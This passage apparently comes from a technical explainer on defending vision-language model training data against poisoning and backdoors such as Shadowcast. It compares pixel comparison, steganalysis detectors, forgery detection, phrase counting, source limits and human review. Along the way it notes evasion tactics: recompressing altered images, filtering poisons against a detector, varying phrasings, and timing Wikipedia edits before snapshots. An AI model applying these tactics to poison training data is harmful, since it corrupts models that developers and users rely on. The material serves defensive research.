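Provenance records can also help after someone has found a poisoned pair. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends a signed log that developers can add to but not delete from. With such a log, a developer who discovers one poisoned pair can find everything else that came from the same source, even if no auditor can recognise the other poisons.

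### Comparing pixels with a known original

Engineers often measure the difference between two versions of an image by the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR),

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding colour values. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means that the versions are more alike.

A Shadowcast alteration changes each colour value by at most 8, so the MSE is at most 64. The PSNR is therefore at least

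$$10\log_{10}\frac{65{,}025}{64} \approx 30.1\ \text{dB}.$$

If the typical change is 4 instead of 8, the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is about 36 dB. Ordinary JPEG compression can also give values between 30 and 40 dB. Without the original, a developer would have to estimate the change from the image alone, and even a perfect estimate of its size would not distinguish an attack from compression.

If the developer has the original image, an exact hash can detect any change but can't distinguish an attack from re-encoding. Comparing pixels can sometimes distinguish them. A JPEG file records how coarsely it was compressed, so the developer can compress the original with the same settings and subtract one version from the other. Little should remain if the website only recompressed the picture, but if an attacker altered it first, at least part of the alteration should remain. Resizing and cropping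 make the comparison harder because the developer has to reproduce those steps as well.

A *perceptual hash* is a code designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly, so it can match a recompressed picture to its original. It would probably also match a Shadowcast picture to the unaltered photograph, because the alteration is small. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attackers can also modify an image to fool the hash.

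A developer who has a trusted original can usually train on it and discard the other version, so comparing the two is more useful for assessing the source of the other version. If a website has altered ten photographs in a way that compression cannot explain, its other pictures are suspect, including those that have no original to compare against.

### Noise, frequency and compression statistics

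Some statistical tests don't need the original image for comparison because they look for pixel patterns that are rare in ordinary photographs. JPEG compression, for example, splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by the strength of its wave patterns, and rounds these strengths to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is 10, the strengths are 0, 10, 20 and so on. An attacker's alteration produces values in between, such as 7 or 13, which a test can detect if the attacker saves the picture without compressing it again.

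Saving the picture as a JPEG again re-rounds the values and hides much of this evidence, but it does not reliably remove the poison. Shadowcast survived compression on three of four tasks. Harmless editing also produces values between the rounding steps, so an irregular pattern shows only that the picture was changed after the earlier compression.

Frequency tests examine fine detail, where attacks on CLIP tend to concentrate. Nie and colleagues measured which frequencies an attacker would change to mislead CLIP most efficiently. They found 89% to 95% of the effect in the middle and high frequencies for four CLIP encoders, including the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 that LLaVA-1.5 uses. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a size of about 16 to do as much damage as an ordinary attack of size 2, and left visible waves in the picture.

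An attacker can't easily move the alteration out of the range that a frequency test examines. But hair, grass and camera noise also contain fine detail, so a test that measures only the amount of detail would flag many clean photographs. A better test has to look at how neighbouring pixels are related.

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) detects adversarial images with methods developed to find messages hidden in images. Hidden messages and attacks both disturb the usual relations between neighbouring pixels. The simpler method, SPAM, calculates the differences between neighbouring pixels along a line and measures how often each difference follows the two before it. It considers only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7³ = 343 probabilities for horizontal and vertical lines and another 343 for diagonals.

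The larger method, SRM, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and records patterns in the prediction errors, giving 34,671 numbers per image. For both methods, a set of simple linear classifiers, rather than a neural network, labels the image as altered or unaltered.

The researchers altered 40,000 photographs from ImageNet to mislead VGG-16, an image classifier. They used 25,000 photographs and their altered versions to train the detectors and 10,000 to test them. The FGSM attack alters an image in a single step, and IGSM takes many small steps. DeepFool and C&W search for a very small alteration that still changes the classifier's answer.

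| Attack | SPAM recall | SPAM false-positive rate | SRM recall | SRM false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM, size 8 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| IGSM, size 2 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 97.0% | 3.3% |
| IGSM, size 8 | 96.0% | 3.9% | 98.1% | 2.0% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 14.5% | 94.9% | 5.6% |
| C&W | 67.8% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |

Shadowcast limits its alterations in the same way as IGSM at size 8, which SRM detected very well. In a dataset with 99,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, SRM would remove 981 poisoned images and about 2,000 clean ones if it performed as it did on IGSM. If it performed as it did on C&W, it would remove 909 poisoned images and about 11,700 clean ones.

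These results probably overstate what a developer would achieve. Each detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, but a developer seldom knows which attack to expect. The clean images all came from one collection, while web images vary in camera, editing and compression, any of which can change the statistics. The tests also did not recompress the altered images before detection, which an attacker could easily do.

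Liu and colleagues point out that their detectors are not neural networks, so an attacker cannot directly apply the usual methods for fooling a neural detector. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can generate many poisons and submit only those that pass. The C&W results show that a smaller alteration is harder to detect even if the attacker ignores the detector.

The researchers improved both methods by giving more weight to pixels that an attack would probably change. On C&W attacks, this raised SRM's recall to 93.4% and lowered its false-positive rate to 7.7%. They found these pixels by attacking the classifier, so the improved versions depend on a neural network.

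### A learned forgery detector

Other forensic tools learn from examples what an edited image looks like. *TruFor* (2022) presents a neural detector that scores each image and marks the areas that seem edited. The detector may make different mistakes from CLIP because it detects traces of editing rather than the picture's content. But its errors still depend on what it learned, since it is also a neural network.

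*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested TruFor on 180 poisoned images. TruFor blocked seven (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, far below the default threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have blocked more poisoned images, but also more clean ones.

The test concerned models that look up images to answer questions, not models in training. An image-editing model, FLUX.2, changed a visible detail in each picture so that the picture supported a wrong answer. If the question was how many toes a rooster has, for example, the attacker would edit the foot. Shadowcast's alterations are faint and spread over the whole picture, so TruFor's recall on them could be higher or lower than 3.89%.

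The result does show that a detector built for a different purpose can miss nearly all poisons of one kind. *TruFor* warns that compression and resizing on social networks can easily remove the traces such tools need. It also notes that false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when manipulated images are rare, as poisoned pairs usually are.

### Counting phrases and sources

An attacker who needs many poisoned image-text pairs may repeat a phrase across the texts. Li and colleagues include a measure of this repetition in TraceGuard. It splits each text into short phrases, counts how many texts in the dataset contain each phrase, and scores each pair by the share of texts that contain its most common phrase. The measure uses only the texts, so altering the images cannot affect it.

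The researchers also tested this measure alone, with a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean pairs. It found all the poisons in Text-Guided Backdoor, 58% in Concept-Guided Backdoor, which links a concept in ordinary pictures to a target phrase, and 28% in BadCLIP, which uses a visual trigger. It found only 2% of the Shadowcast poisons and none of the MP-Nav poisons, fewer than flagging 5% of the pairs at random would have found.

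Shadowcast's texts describe different photographs in varied language, and their phrases were less common than those in the clean texts. Searching for rare phrases would also flag every unusual but legitimate caption. Counting repeated phrases works better when the attack depends on a particular wording, but even then the attacker can sometimes alternate between several phrasings, as the adaptive version of Text-Guided Backdoor did.

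Captions often share ordinary phrases such as "a man standing in", which cause false alarms. A developer can reduce these false alarms by looking for long phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated image-caption pairs. Such a search would easily find the 798 identical birthday-cake captions in CC3M.

Developers can also count how many pairs come from each website or account and set a limit. With a limit of 10 pairs per website, an attack that needs 1,000 poisoned pairs requires at least 100 websites instead of perhaps one. The limit works whatever the images look like, but it removes clean data from large, legitimate sources. It does little against attacks that need few pairs. At that limit, 50 Shadowcast pairs would require only five sources, and ImgTrojan worked with a single image.

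The NSA guidance suggests a stricter rule for data collected from the open web, where there is often no trusted original to hash. A developer could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to place the same poisoned pair on many sites. The rule would also exclude photographs that appear only once, and it works only if the sites are independent, even though one person can own all of them.

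### Human review

A person doesn't use the target's encoder, so an alteration made for that encoder has no special effect on human judgement. A careful reviewer can tell a cat from a dog, or see that a jailbreak prompt does not describe a photograph. People can also notice errors in details that CLIP fails to record, such as the direction a dog is facing.

Human reviewers will usually miss a clean-label collision such as Shadowcast, even if they spend longer on the text, because the text is correct. The NSA guidance also warns that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model.

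At ten seconds per pair, human review of 665,000 pairs would take about 1,850 hours, nearly a year of full-time work. Developers therefore tend to have people check only a sample, or only the pairs that a filter has flagged. A small sample will probably not include a rare poison, and reviewers who see only flagged pairs cannot find anything the filter missed.

Attackers can exploit the delay on Wikipedia, for example. Volunteers often correct malicious edits, but the copies used for training data are made at predictable times, so an attacker can make an edit just before a copy, when volunteers have too little time to correct it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if there had been no other defences.

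The same work estimates that extending the time for review from five minutes to one day would let volunteers reverse 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%. The estimate is based on edits that someone eventually reversed, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed. More time helps volunteers catch visible vandalism, but they still would not be able to see a feature collision.

Reviewers could do better if they also had a description from an auditor that uses the target's encoder. If the auditor identifies Trump in a picture that plainly shows Biden, the reviewer can see the conflict at once. The reviewer then replaces the unrelated encoder in the disagreement test, but the test has the same weakness if the collision is incomplete.

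### Where these checks add most

An independent check adds little if it rarely detects the poison. If an auditor misses 20% of the poisoned pairs, the joint-miss formula shows that adding an independent check with TruFor's recall of 3.89% would reduce the misses only to 19.2%. Adding a second auditor that also misses 20% would reduce them to 12%, even with an error correlation of 0.5, because that auditor detects 80% of the poisoned pairs.

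An exact hash is most useful when a trusted record predates the attack, because it then detects every later change, including those no auditor would notice. Phrase counts help most when an attack depends on repeated wording, and human review helps most when the text is visibly false. Provenance logs are most useful for tracing related pairs once someone has found a poisoned one.

None of these checks helps much with a Shadowcast pair that an attacker publishes as a new photograph. There is no earlier file to compare it with, a missing signature is normal, the wording is varied and the description is true. Pixel statistics could reveal the alteration, and SRM's 98.1% recall on IGSM makes them worth trying. But none of the studies discussed here has tested them on Shadowcast images, let alone on images that the attacker has recompressed.
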